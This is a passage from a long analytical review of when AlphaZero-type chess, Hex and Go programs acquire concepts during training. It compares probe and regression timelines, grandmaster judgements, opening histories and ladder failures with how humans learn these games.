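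In the preprint, material starts to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. The *PNAS* version averages over three training runs and tests for statistical significance, which gives earlier starting points.

| Training step | Change | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space have weights distinguishable from zero | Value regression, 2022 |
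| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility do too | Value regression, 2022 |
| About 16,000 | Material clearly affects the value | Value regression, 2021 |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts become readable | Probes |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gain substantial weight | Value regression |
| By 64,000 | r² for Stockfish's total score passes 0.75 | Probes, 2021 |
| After 100,000 | Material becomes harder to read from later blocks | Probes, 2022 |
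| About 128,000 | Piece values are close to the conventional ones | Value regression |

The two versions don't really conflict, because 2,000 steps is when the weight becomes distinguishable from zero, which can happen long before it is large enough to matter. The timeline is still somewhat imprecise. Elsewhere in the *PNAS* version, McGrath and colleagues say that the network learned material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and that the value came to include mobility over the same period, but their own regression gives mobility little weight before 32,000.

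The weights are hard to interpret because, as in the four-in-a-row regression, the measures are correlated. A player who has won a rook, for example, usually also has more mobility and more threats. And if the network's predictions become more confident, with values nearer to −1 and 1, all the weights can grow while their relative sizes stay the same. This could explain some of the rise from 32,000 steps onward.

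Imbalance shows why both the probes and the regression are necessary. Probes can recover it from the early blocks but not from the last one. In the regression, it has a very small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon falls back to about zero. The network evidently computes something from which imbalance can be recovered but makes little or no use of it in judging the position. A timeline based on the probes alone would have listed imbalance among the concepts AlphaZero acquired.

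McGrath and colleagues also repeated the probing on a network trained from a different random seed and included plots for the full set of concepts. Their runs differed in some ways, such as which defence they preferred in a well-known opening. The regression gives the clearest summary across runs. Averaged over three seeds, material and space reach significance before king safety, threats and mobility. With only three runs, this is moderate evidence, and an average doesn't show whether each run followed the same order.

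All three runs refreshed the game-playing network at the same rate. A slower rate would probably have delayed everything on the timeline, not only the familiar openings. The order of events might change less than their timing, but these runs can't establish that.

### Use before encoding in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested both what an AlphaZero-type program that had learned Hex could do and what its network encoded. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. One tries to build a chain from top to bottom and the other from left to right. Much of the skill lies in recognising patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the *bridge*, in which two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other.

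Lovering and colleagues chose nine Hex patterns, seven about making or stopping connections and two about cells that aren't worth filling. They examined 21 checkpoints of a program that played on a 9 × 9 board. Their probes resembled those in the chess study, but they used a stricter control, in which they moved every cell of the board to a new place, using the same rearrangement each time. The shuffled boards contain the same information but no longer make sense as Hex, so a probe that is equally accurate on them hasn't detected anything that depends on understanding the game. A concept's score is the difference in accuracy between real and shuffled boards.

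To test whether AlphaZero used the patterns, researchers built 100 boards for each of the seven connection patterns. On each board, the program would win if it used the pattern correctly and lose if it didn't. They needed such boards because AlphaZero isn't rewarded for winning quickly. From one winning position, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. On an ordinary board, a slow win could easily have looked like a failure to learn the pattern. For the other two patterns, the researchers tested whether the program left the useless cells empty as it played the game out against itself.

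The program generally began to use the patterns before its network encoded them. With search, it started passing the tests about halfway through training, earlier than the policy did on its own, and test performance generally began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the patterns first and the network learns them later, as it learns to predict the search's choices. This fits the training cycle, in which the search is always a little ahead of the policy. However, they defined the first improvement as a 5 per cent rise over the starting value, and a 5 per cent rise in games won isn't clearly equivalent to a 5 per cent rise in probe accuracy. Which improved first could therefore depend partly on that threshold.

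McGrath and colleagues probed the network without its search. If the same thing happens in chess, AlphaZero as a whole could have used search to find and defend against attacks on its king some time before the network encoded anything about king safety. The timeline would then record when AlphaZero no longer needed search to work these things out, and the program might have acquired the abilities in a different order.

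Lovering and colleagues found no obvious order in which the program learned the patterns. Simple and complicated ones developed in parallel. The program's network has no built-in information about which cells touch, and it did not learn this early either. They checked whether its first layer represented neighbouring cells in similar ways, and it began to do so at about the midpoint of training, only after the program had started to pass the tests. By the fifteenth of twenty checkpoints after the start, the nearest neighbours it had learned were almost all correct.

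No person could learn in that order, because using a bridge requires seeing which cells touch. The program can, because its search applies the rules of the game and can find winning moves regardless of what the network has learned. This weakens the argument that the structure of a task must impose the same sequence on every learner. Even if one skill depends on another in principle, a program can acquire them in the reverse order if some other part of it supplies what is missing.

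Hex may be a poor place to look for an order. Most of the Hex patterns concern connections between pieces, whereas chess concepts range from counting pieces to judging an attack. The main results also come from one trained program, and its 21 checkpoints may be too few to separate patterns that it learned in quick succession. Still, the results mean that AlphaZero's training doesn't produce an order from simple to complex in every game.

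Neither study shows that the encoded concepts cause the moves. Lovering and colleagues say they did not check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board led the program to misplay it. The regression on AlphaZero's value likewise shows only which concepts correlate with a high value. A causal test would be to alter the activations that encode a concept and check whether the value or the moves change as expected.

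### Concepts without a name

Probes can only detect concepts that somebody has already defined. Their scores were low before 32,000 steps, but AlphaZero might have been learning a lot during that time that no chess player has a word for. There is a hint of this in Hex, where the program began to favour the correct move well before it could pass the tests, and Lovering and colleagues could not identify what it had learned by then.

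The same problem affects the end of training. McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the activations into a small number of recurring patterns without any list of concepts. Some of these patterns made sense to a chess player, but most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) call studying a machine's knowledge through human concepts a bias, and look for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) has a similar aim for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

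The test positions also introduce a bias, because they come from human games, mostly good ones, while an early checkpoint has learned from games that were little better than random. A network at step 10,000 might represent king safety quite well in the chaotic positions it trained on but badly in quiet positions from master games. Testing each checkpoint on positions from its own games would show whether some concepts emerge earlier than the published timeline suggests, but it would make the checkpoints harder to compare, since each would be tested on different positions.

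The results also depend on the form of the probe. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations will miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated way. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used a probe for Leela that multiplies pairs of activations, which can detect relations that a weighted sum can't. But a probe that is too powerful may compute the concept itself, in which case its success reveals little about the network.

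Several later studies probed finished chess networks, so they can compare layers but not training steps. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that human concepts fade in the deeper layers, a result that held for three kinds of probe. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows Stockfish's concepts through the layers of another network and reports that they swing widely in the early layers and are stable from the sixth to the tenth. These results don't show that a network learns the concepts in its early layers first, because training adjusts all the layers together. In a network trained on Hex, the first layer was still learning the layout of the board halfway through training.

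Pálsson and Björnsson examined the neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use to evaluate positions, and found piece values close to those in chess books. A similar regression thus gave sensible results for a very different network, which is a useful check on the method. They could not tell when the network learned those values, because they too had only the finished version.

### The comparison with human beginners

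In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues used the phrase "consistent with initial human learning" without measuring any human learners or citing a study of them at that point. The *PNAS* version omits the phrase but still says, also without a source, that simple piece values are among the first things a beginner learns. Few chess teachers would disagree, but AlphaZero learned only from the results of its games, without the teachers that beginners have.

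For the rest of the order, there isn't even common knowledge about how people learn. No study that McGrath and colleagues cite shows whether people learn about mobility before king safety or after it. Some details of AlphaZero's order look unlike a human beginner's. Space reached significance at the same time as material, though most books treat control of the centre as a more advanced subject than counting pieces. Threats came later than both, although noticing that a piece is under attack must be one of the first things a new player learns. These mismatches are only suggestive, because Stockfish's formulas for space and threats differ from what a teacher means by the words. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, described a broadly similar order based on games between checkpoints, but he was comparing versions of AlphaZero with one another, not with people.

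To get the missing human data, researchers could ask new players to judge a few hundred positions every month. They could then use the same regression to fit each person's judgements to the same six concepts and see which weights grew first. People who had taught themselves from the rules would make the best comparison, though they may be hard to find.

The study establishes that AlphaZero came to value material before it gave much weight to king safety, and that it can't have picked up this order by imitation. It is harder to tell whether optimisation or task structure explains the order, because both predict that material should come early. Counting pieces is about the simplest useful calculation that a network can perform on a chess board, which would fit the optimisation explanation. It is also likely to be useful from the start, which would fit the task-structure explanation. By step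 2,000 the program had replaced its game-playing network only twice, so its games must still have been close to random. The side with more pieces probably wins more of such games, whereas an exposed king does little harm against an opponent who can't organise an attack.

The early self-play games could help separate the two explanations. If an exposed king predicted defeat in those games about as well as missing pieces did, and the network still learned about material first, the better explanation would be that counting pieces is simpler. If king safety predicted almost nothing until the program had learned to attack, the order would follow from the game and the players' skill, and a person learning only from games against other beginners might show it too.

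## Matches between training checkpoints and grandmasters' judgements

A strong player reviewing a program's games can notice anything that decides them, even if no researcher has built a probe for it. McGrath and colleagues therefore had AlphaZero's checkpoints play one another and asked Vladimir Kramnik what separated the winners from the losers. Kramnik answered before seeing the study's measurements, so they can't have influenced him.

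### What Kramnik saw in the games

Each of the three pairings matched a checkpoint against one with twice as much training, and Kramnik received 100 games from each.

He found steps 16,000 and 32,000 the easiest to compare. The earlier checkpoint estimated piece values crudely and misjudged material in complicated positions. It entered exchanges that left it with fewer pieces, and lost. The later checkpoint valued material soundly and exploited these mistakes.

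The main difference between the checkpoints at steps 32,000 and 64,000 was how well they handled king safety in unbalanced positions, for example when one side has more pieces and the other has an attack. The later checkpoint sometimes gave up material for a long-term attack. The earlier one underestimated the danger, and it also overrated its own attacks and ended up in lost positions. Kramnik added that the later checkpoint seemed somewhat stronger in every respect.

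Kramnik again saw a difference in king safety between steps 64,000 and 128,000. The later checkpoint was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend, keep the extra material and win. He saw less difference in positional play and endgames.

In the *PNAS* version, McGrath and colleagues report that the checkpoint from step 32,000 won all 100 games against its predecessor. The one from step 64,000 won 79, drew 20 and lost one. The one from step 128,000 won 52 and lost 8, but the paper lists only 20 draws, which leaves 20 games unaccounted for. If there were 40 draws, its score was 0.72, a lead of about 164 Elo points, which is close to a separate measurement described below.

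A perfect score has no finite Elo equivalent, because the formula never gives an expected score of exactly 1. But a player who wins 100 games in a row very probably has an expected score above 0.97, which means a lead of at least 600 points. The next two leads are 363 and 164 points, even though the amount of training between checkpoints doubles each time. Per thousand training steps, the gain falls from at least 38 points to about 11 and then to fewer than 3. The fastest improvement came between the checkpoints where Kramnik saw the program learn to handle material.

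Kramnik's comparison has a limitation that applies to any study of games between improving players. A game mainly shows the weakness that decided it. If one side keeps losing a rook by move twenty, neither side's king safety is likely to matter. The checkpoint from step 32,000 may already have been better at defending its king than the one from step 16,000, but their games might not show it. Kramnik's sequence could therefore be the order in which skills begin to decide games, rather than the order in which the program learned them.

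Material also came before king safety in the value regression, which doesn't have this problem because it estimates each concept's weight separately at every checkpoint. This agreement makes Kramnik's reading of the first two pairings more convincing than the games alone would.

### Tactical and positional openings

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed, from its self-play games, to acquire tactical skill before positional skill. To test this, he chose ten opening lines that lead to sharp, tactical play, including lines from the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian Defence, and ten that lead to quieter, positional play, including lines from the Berlin Defence and the Queen's Gambit. In opening theory, all twenty are considered roughly equal for White and Black.

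McGrath and colleagues then had the checkpoints play 100 games from each line, or 1,000 per set, at about one second a move. Each checkpoint played both colours.

| Later against earlier checkpoint | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
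| 128,000 against 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

In the first row, the later checkpoint's score is

0.823 + ½ × 0.136 = 0.891.

Solving the Elo formula for the difference in rating gives

d = 400 log₁₀(0.891 / 0.109) ≈ 365.

The other rows work the same way, although the second comes to 341 and not the printed 343.

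The later checkpoint gained more in tactical openings in both intervals, by 22 points and then by 29. McGrath and colleagues call the difference marginal and the evidence circumstantial. They also say that tactical skill might develop "before or faster" than positional skill, but developing earlier and developing faster are separate claims. The main text of the *PNAS* version omits the experiment.

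If every game were independent, the first gap of 22 points would have a standard error of about 18, so it could easily be due to chance. The second gap of 29 points would have a standard error of about 12, which makes it harder to dismiss. But the real uncertainty is larger in both cases, because the same two programs may play similar games whenever they start from the same line, and ten lines are a small sample of tactical or positional chess.

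Draws are a bigger problem, because they pull the score towards a half and are much more common in the quiet openings. Leaving them out reverses the result. In the first interval, the later checkpoint won 95 per cent of the games that had a winner in the tactical openings and 98 per cent in the positional ones. In the second interval, it won 81 and 91 per cent. Sharp positions also give the weaker side more chances of a lucky win, so these figures don't show that AlphaZero learned positional play first. But the direction of the effect depends on how we count draws, so the Elo gap is weak evidence about skill.

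The second interval also includes the tenfold cut in the learning rate at step 100,000. The cut affected the whole network, so it would explain the gap only if it improved tactical play more than other play. This is possible because smaller weight updates could make the network's choices steadier, which may help most in positions where one wrong move loses at once.

Even a large and certain gap wouldn't establish that the program learns tactics first. A program that does so should improve more in tactical play early on and more in positional play later. The experiment found only the first half of this pattern. The tactical lead grew slightly from one interval to the next, and no match tested a checkpoint beyond step 128,000, about 13 per cent of the way through training, so any period in which positional skill catches up would have to come after that. The results are equally consistent with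 a program that learns tactics first and one that learns both together but gains more from the tactics.

The openings also separate the two skills imperfectly. An opening fixes only the first few moves, and a player can still lose a quiet game by overlooking a fork. Puzzles with a single tactical solution, and positions where the best move is a quiet improvement, would test each checkpoint more directly.

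### Search depth as an explanation

McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search delays positional skill. A tactical sequence wins material or gives checkmate within a few moves, so even a shallow search can find it, but the benefit of a better pawn structure may take dozens of moves to appear. The search can look far enough ahead to evaluate slow plans only after the policy has narrowed, as it did in the four-in-a-row networks.

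This is plausible, but AlphaZero has another way to learn about slow advantages. Its value estimates are trained on the final results of games. If players with weak pawns lose more often, the network can learn to give those positions lower values even if the search never reaches the endgame in which the pawns are lost. Similarly, a person can avoid a weak pawn without calculating how it would be lost.

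The regression evidence on this point is mixed. In the preprint, space, a positional concept, has a low weight in the value and emerges late, as the search explanation would predict. In the *PNAS* version, its weight is distinguishable from zero as early as material's.

The explanation is also easy to test by giving the checkpoint from step 32,000 ten times as long for each move. If search depth holds positional play back, the extra time should help more in the quiet openings than in the sharp ones. If the checkpoint gains at least as much in the sharp ones, the delay must come from what the network has learned to evaluate.

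The two explanations affect the comparison with people differently. A limit on search depth would come from AlphaZero's design, and a program with another kind of search might not have it. People learn tactics early partly because teachers start with them, so a similar order in a person could have a different cause.

### One judge and a human vocabulary

Kramnik's assessment is most useful as a source of hypotheses, because he could explain why a side lost, while a match result only shows that it did. He also noticed that one checkpoint overrated its own attacks, which a single measure of king safety would not show.

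Kramnik's assessment is much weaker as a measurement. He was the only judge, so we can't tell whether another grandmaster would have described the same differences. He was also a co-author, and neither version of the paper states whether he knew which checkpoint had trained longer. In the first pairing this would have been obvious anyway, because one side won every game. A judge who knows he is looking at an early checkpoint may expect beginners' mistakes and notice crude exchanges more readily than other errors.

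Several judges could independently sort a shuffled set of games by checkpoint pairing, without seeing the checkpoints' names, and explain their choices. If they sorted the games correctly and gave the same reasons, the stages would be visible to people with no expectations about the order. Including some games between two copies of the same checkpoint would show how often judges find a theme even when there is no difference in training.

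Adding more judges would not solve the vocabulary problem. Chess players have the term "king safety" and will use it for any change that affects attacks on the king. If AlphaZero had improved in several unrelated ways that all helped against attacks, judges might describe them as one skill. If an improvement resembled nothing in chess teaching, they might only remark vaguely that the program was stronger in every respect, which is roughly what Kramnik said about step 64,000.

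*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* suggests that a description in familiar chess terms could leave out much of what a network does, especially in the later steps of its calculation. In the finished grandmaster-level network it examines, accuracy for concepts such as control of the centre fell from as much as 85 per cent in the early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper ones.

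### Concepts from late in training

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, started from the network and looked for concepts that chess players might not have. AlphaZero's training history helped them find these:

1. They looked for positions in which the final network and the checkpoint from step 512,000 preferred different moves. The earlier version was only 75 Elo points weaker, so it would still score about 39 per cent against the final one. A preference that changes this late probably depends on something subtler than counting pieces.
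2. In such a position, the tree search supplies a good continuation and some inferior ones. An optimisation procedure then finds a direction in the network's activations, a weighted combination of them, that scores higher along the good continuation than along the others. This direction is a candidate concept.
3. They checked whether the concept was *teachable*. An earlier checkpoint that did not yet choose the right moves trained on some examples of the concept, and the researchers tested it on others. If it did no better, they discarded the concept.
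4. They also checked whether the concept was *novel*. They tried to reconstruct its direction from activations on human games and from activations on AlphaZero's games. If AlphaZero's games allowed a better reconstruction, they treated the concept as containing something that the human games lacked.

The concepts that remained had no names, so the researchers presented them as sets of puzzles with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions. Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik, first attempted puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

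Chance alone is a possible but not very likely explanation. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard and nobody learned anything, each grandmaster would be no more likely to improve than to get worse, and all four would improve at most one time in sixteen.

It is less clear what the participants learned. They may have picked up the individual concepts, or a more general habit of considering moves that AlphaZero tends to choose and a grandmaster would normally reject. They may also have just become used to the format, or the final set could have been easier, since there were so few puzzles. Every participant saw the solutions, so there was no control group. It would have helped to include puzzles on a concept the participants had not studied, because equal improvement on those would have shown that they had not learned the particular concepts.

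The 2025 version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, claims that a machine can discover new knowledge and teach it at the highest human level. Four people's scores are weak evidence for the claim about teaching. The claim about discovery is better supported because it also rests on the tests with networks. But "novel" here means poorly represented in a particular collection of human games, and a grandmaster might know an idea well but seldom have a chance to play it.

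If the concepts are new to people, AlphaZero learns things later in its training that human players ordinarily never learn. If the grandmasters' improvement reflects real learning, it suggests that people can understand these concepts after seeing examples. In that case, what human players learn, and when, depends partly on which ideas earlier players happened to discover.

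## Opening play during training compared with the history of human chess and Go

A network's training could resemble the history of a game's theory even if it doesn't resemble one person's learning. Openings are useful for testing this because every game has one and databases show what people played in each period. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's first moves with five centuries of human ones, and studies of Go tracked when well-known patterns appeared during training.

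### Five centuries of first moves

The human games came from the ChessBase Mega Database, whose earliest game was played in Valencia in 1475. McGrath and colleagues used all 135 available games from 1400 to 1800, 1,175 from 1800 to 1850 and 9,615 from 1850 to 1900. From 1900 on, they took roughly 10,000 games a decade, sampling at random from games of at least 20 moves until 1970 and then choosing games by the highest-rated players.

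Most of the early games begin with 1.e4, in which White moves the pawn in front of the king two squares. In the early twentieth century 1.d4, the same advance by the queen's pawn, became slightly more popular, and more flexible moves such as 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 gained ground later. AlphaZero's policy started by giving all twenty possible moves about the same probability and then dropped most of them. Its entropy therefore fell, while that of human first moves rose. The last column gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy:

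| | First-move entropy | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three seeds | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed as the network learned which to reject, while the human range widened as players came to accept more first moves as worth playing. This difference is largely due to where each started. An untrained network's choice of first move has maximum entropy, so learning any preference must lower it. The entropy of the human record starts close to zero, so almost any change would raise it. People presumably also once tried out first moves without knowing which were good, but no games from that time survive.

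The network entropy also describes a single player, while the human entropy describes a whole population. If half of all players always opened with 1.e4 and the other half always with 1.d4, the human entropy would be 1 bit even though no player ever varied their first move. A single player's repertoire might have narrowed over a career while the population's widened.

Noise in self-play makes the final figures hard to compare. To keep the training games varied, AlphaZero mixed random noise into the policy's probabilities with a weight of 25 per cent before searching, and the policy learned to predict the search's choices. A network that divided its probability equally among four moves would have an entropy of 2 bits. If it also reproduced the noise in full, each of those moves would have a probability of 20 per cent and each of the other sixteen 1.25 per cent, raising the entropy to 3.12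 bits. The real effect must be smaller, because the search soon stops exploring moves that look bad. Still, the trained networks may be about as selective as modern grandmasters, despite their higher entropy.

The early human figure comes from only 135 games. An entropy of 0.33 bits is what we would get if 94 per cent of them began with 1.e4 and the rest, about eight games, with one other move. Eight more games with that other move would raise the entropy to about 0.53 bits, still far below 1.87, so the widening is probably real, at least in the surviving record. It is harder to know how well that record represents early chess, since most games must have gone unrecorded. The sampling method also changed in 1970, so part of any later trend could come from sampling stronger players.

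These problems have less effect on comparisons of the order in which openings were adopted. AlphaZero began playing 1.e4 and 1.d4 at about the same time, whereas human players relied mainly on 1.e4 for centuries before other first moves became common.

### The rapid adoption of standard openings

For about the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's first-move probabilities stayed nearly even. The probabilities of 1.d4 and 1.e4 then rose quickly over about 30,000 steps, with the main rise of 1.e4 taking only 10,000, or 1 per cent of the training. Black's replies changed over the same period. Four standard answers to 1.e4 (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) started with 20 per cent of the probability, an even share for four of twenty possible moves, and had 80 per cent by about step 60,000. After 1.e4 e5, the network began to give weight to both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, then dropped 2.d4 almost as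 fast as it had adopted it.

The jump in the probability of an opening move is some of the better evidence for a stage in AlphaZero's training. Probability is a continuous measure, so a pass-or-fail score can't have created the jump. The probability also stayed level for a long time beforehand, which makes steady improvement an unlikely explanation. The jump happens around when probes start to detect many chess concepts.

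McGrath and colleagues suggest that the delay occurred because a good opening brings a tangible advantage only once the network has learned enough about the value of the pieces. The choice between 1.e4 and the weaker 1.f3 will seldom decide a game between players who regularly leave a rook undefended. The random games that filled the training store at the start did not cause the delay, since the network used up that many positions in fewer than 250 steps, and by step 25,000 the program had replaced its game-playing network 25 times.

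Self-play may then have sped up the change. As the policy favoured 1.e4 more, the program played more games that began with it, and the network had more chances to learn to play the resulting positions. Human fashions in openings can work in a similar way, because players study what their opponents are likely to play.

The recorded history of chess has no counterpart to these steps. By the time of the Valencia game, players already had a favourite first move and presumably knew that a rook was worth more than a knight. A comparison of the two histories must therefore align the start of the human record with some point after AlphaZero's rapid adoption of openings, but the data don't determine exactly which point.

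### Four seeds and the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest openings still in regular use. It begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, with White's bishop attacking the knight that defends Black's central pawn. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, which challenges the bishop with a pawn. The alternative 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, had a reputation for being slightly worse but became fashionable after Vladimir Kramnik championed it at the top level.

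McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from four random seeds and compared the policies in this position after a million steps:

| Network | 3...Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Seed 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Seed 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Seed 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two networks settled on the Berlin and two on 3...a6, but all four gave the two moves a combined probability of between 93 and 95 per cent. So training reliably led to the same pair of good replies, and which one the network favoured was a matter of chance. According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major difference between the two in opening theory, so there is little reason for every run to favour the same one. Four runs are too few to estimate the odds, and an even split would not be surprising even if one reply were the usual outcome.

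McGrath and colleagues examined a network that came to prefer the Berlin defence soon after it had mastered the basics. They present this as a notable difference from human players, who took a long time to appreciate the defence. However, the difference depends on the random seed, because the first and fourth networks settled on the traditional human choice.

Human players may have neglected the Berlin because its merits are hard to see, or because 3...a6 became popular early and later players built on it. Human chess history is in effect a single run, so we can't tell which. Training runs with different random seeds make historical accident a more plausible explanation, because the same learning process can end with either move.

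Each of the four networks has a clear favourite, but averaging the seeds would hide this because the mean probabilities are nearly equal, at about 49 per cent for the Berlin and 45 per cent for 3...a6.

### Corner sequences in AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The nearest equivalent to chess openings is *joseki*, established sequences of moves in the corners. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained without human games, in October 2017, two months before AlphaZero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes what the program played during its first training run of about three days and 4.9 million games.

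"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" gives two timelines of corner play during AlphaGo Zero's training. The first shows when each of five human joseki, or standard corner sequences, first appeared in self-play. The second shows five corner sequences that the program played most often at different times. After 10 hours, the most frequent was a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point on the third line from both edges. Professionals often play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later switched from the common version to a new variation.

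In both games, the program tried inferior opening moves, found standard human ones, and kept changing after that. The final step in Go resembles human practice, since professionals also revise their joseki. But Silver and colleagues don't say when people invented the five sequences, so the timelines can't show whether AlphaGo Zero found them in the historical order. A first appearance is also weak evidence of learning, because the program played about 68,000 games an hour on average and a short sequence may turn up in one of them by accident. The timeline of the program's favourite sequences is more informative, but it comes from one run, and another seed might have settled on other corner moves, as different seeds did with the Ruy Lopez.

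In the first of three sample games, from hour 3, both sides focused greedily on capturing stones, which Silver and colleagues compare to the play of a human beginner. The game from hour 19 showed the basics of territory, influence and life-and-death (which groups of stones can permanently escape capture). The game from hour 70 had several simultaneous battles and ended in a win by half a point. This progression resembles the path many Go students take, but the comparison with beginners is the researchers' impression of a single short game.

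DeepMind (2017) described the program as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. That description fits much of what the program had learned by the end, but a learner can acquire the same knowledge in any order.

### Why ladders came late

The best-known mismatch between neural network training and human learning involves ladders. Teachers introduce ladders to beginners very early, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. This compares the network with individual beginners rather than with the history of Go theory.

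A group of stones stays on the board as long as it has a *liberty*, an empty point next to it. A ladder works as follows:

1. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty and threatens to fill it.
2. The defender adds a stone on that point, which gives the group two liberties.
3. The attacker fills one of them so that the group again has only one, and the defender must extend in a new direction.
4. The pattern repeats in a zigzag across the board. At the edge the defender can't gain a second liberty, and the attacker captures the whole group.

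If the defender already has a stone in the ladder's path, the group can connect to it and escape, leaving the attacker with a long line of badly placed stones. A stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide whether the first move was very good or a serious mistake.

The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explains that novices soon learn to extrapolate the simple repeating pattern of a ladder. A player can follow the diagonal and check for a stone in the way, without working out each capture threat. AlphaGo Zero had no such shortcut. Facebook AI (2019), describing a later program, notes that ladders rely on anticipation more than many other sequences do, and that a player may need to look 30 or more moves ahead.

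The rough formula for search depth from four-in-a-row, d ≈ log₂ N / H, shows why that is difficult. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations (N) for each move. To search 30 moves deep, its policy would need an entropy (H) of about 0.35 bits per move, or roughly 93 per cent of the probability on one move at every step. With an untrained policy that spreads its probability over the whole board, the search would reach a depth of little more than one move. The search can follow a long ladder only if the policy already gives each reply nearly all the probability, but the policy normally learns to do this from the search. In Hex, by contrast, the patterns were short enough for the search to find before the network encoded them.

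The network's structure adds another difficulty. Each of its convolutional layers combines information only from neighbouring points. Each block has two such layers, so information about a stone at one edge needs at least nine blocks to reach the opposite edge. The network has enough blocks, but unlike people, who can look across the board, it must learn to pass the right information along the whole diagonal.

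### Ladders and professional moves in ELF OpenGo

Silver and colleagues gave no measurements of ladder play. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported them in *ELF OpenGo* for their open-source version of AlphaZero for Go. They trained a network for 1.5 million steps on about 20 million self-play games. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, so the ladder failures they found occurred in a program of superhuman strength.

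The ladder test measured how often each checkpoint chose a mistaken move in the decisive positions from 100 games, and in rotated and mirrored copies of those positions. The games came from a server where computer programs play one another. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed constant, got worse after each cut in the rate and then recovered. The network still made mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced them but did not remove them.

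The network therefore didn't learn ladders at any clear moment, and a date for when it "acquired" them would depend on the chosen threshold. It also got worse at ladders after each cut, which shows that a training schedule can temporarily reverse progress on a skill. A timeline of first appearances would miss this. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks aren't well suited to ladders and end up memorising particular situations.

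These were difficult ladders, though, and no human beginners attempted the same positions. A beginner who can follow a ladder on an empty board may also misjudge one in a crowded middle game. It is still clear that people grasp the principle after a few examples, while a network that could beat professionals applied it inconsistently.

Tian and colleagues also compared the network's choices with moves from 1,000 professional games played between 2011 and 2015, before professionals could have learned from AlphaGo. Agreement rose to about 46 per cent by step 125,000, a twelfth of the way through training, and then levelled off. The particular moves on which the network and the professionals agreed may still have changed after that. The network kept getting stronger, matching the prototype after about a million steps and winning 60 per cent of games against it by the end.

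The self-taught AlphaGo Zero was also stronger but less humanlike than a network trained on human games. It predicted professional moves less accurately, but was beating that network within 24 hours of training.

Tian and colleagues expected their network to learn Go backwards, from the endgame to the opening. Early in training, the network can detect the real result only near the end of a game, and learning which endings are good should then help it evaluate earlier positions. To test this, they measured how often the network's moves matched those of professionals in moves 1 to 60, 61 to 120 and 121 to 180. Agreement lagged in the opening but improved at nearly the same rate in the two later periods. The lag came partly from *overfitting* early in training, when the network learned its limited set of games too closely. Opening positions also allow more good moves, so a network can play them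 well and still choose different moves from a professional. The results only weakly support the idea that the network learns backwards. Many professional games also continue well past move 180, so the final period may not be a pure test of endgames.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the trouble with ladders. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a much larger test, using 1,655,000 ladder patterns from an online collection of games, half of which ended in escape. The researchers froze trained networks and trained only a small added part to predict the result, much like the probes used on AlphaZero. Like Tian and colleagues, they concluded that programs of this type struggle to recognise ladders fully. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders as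 an example of the flaws in such programs, but it relies on the 2019 result rather than a new test of current ones.

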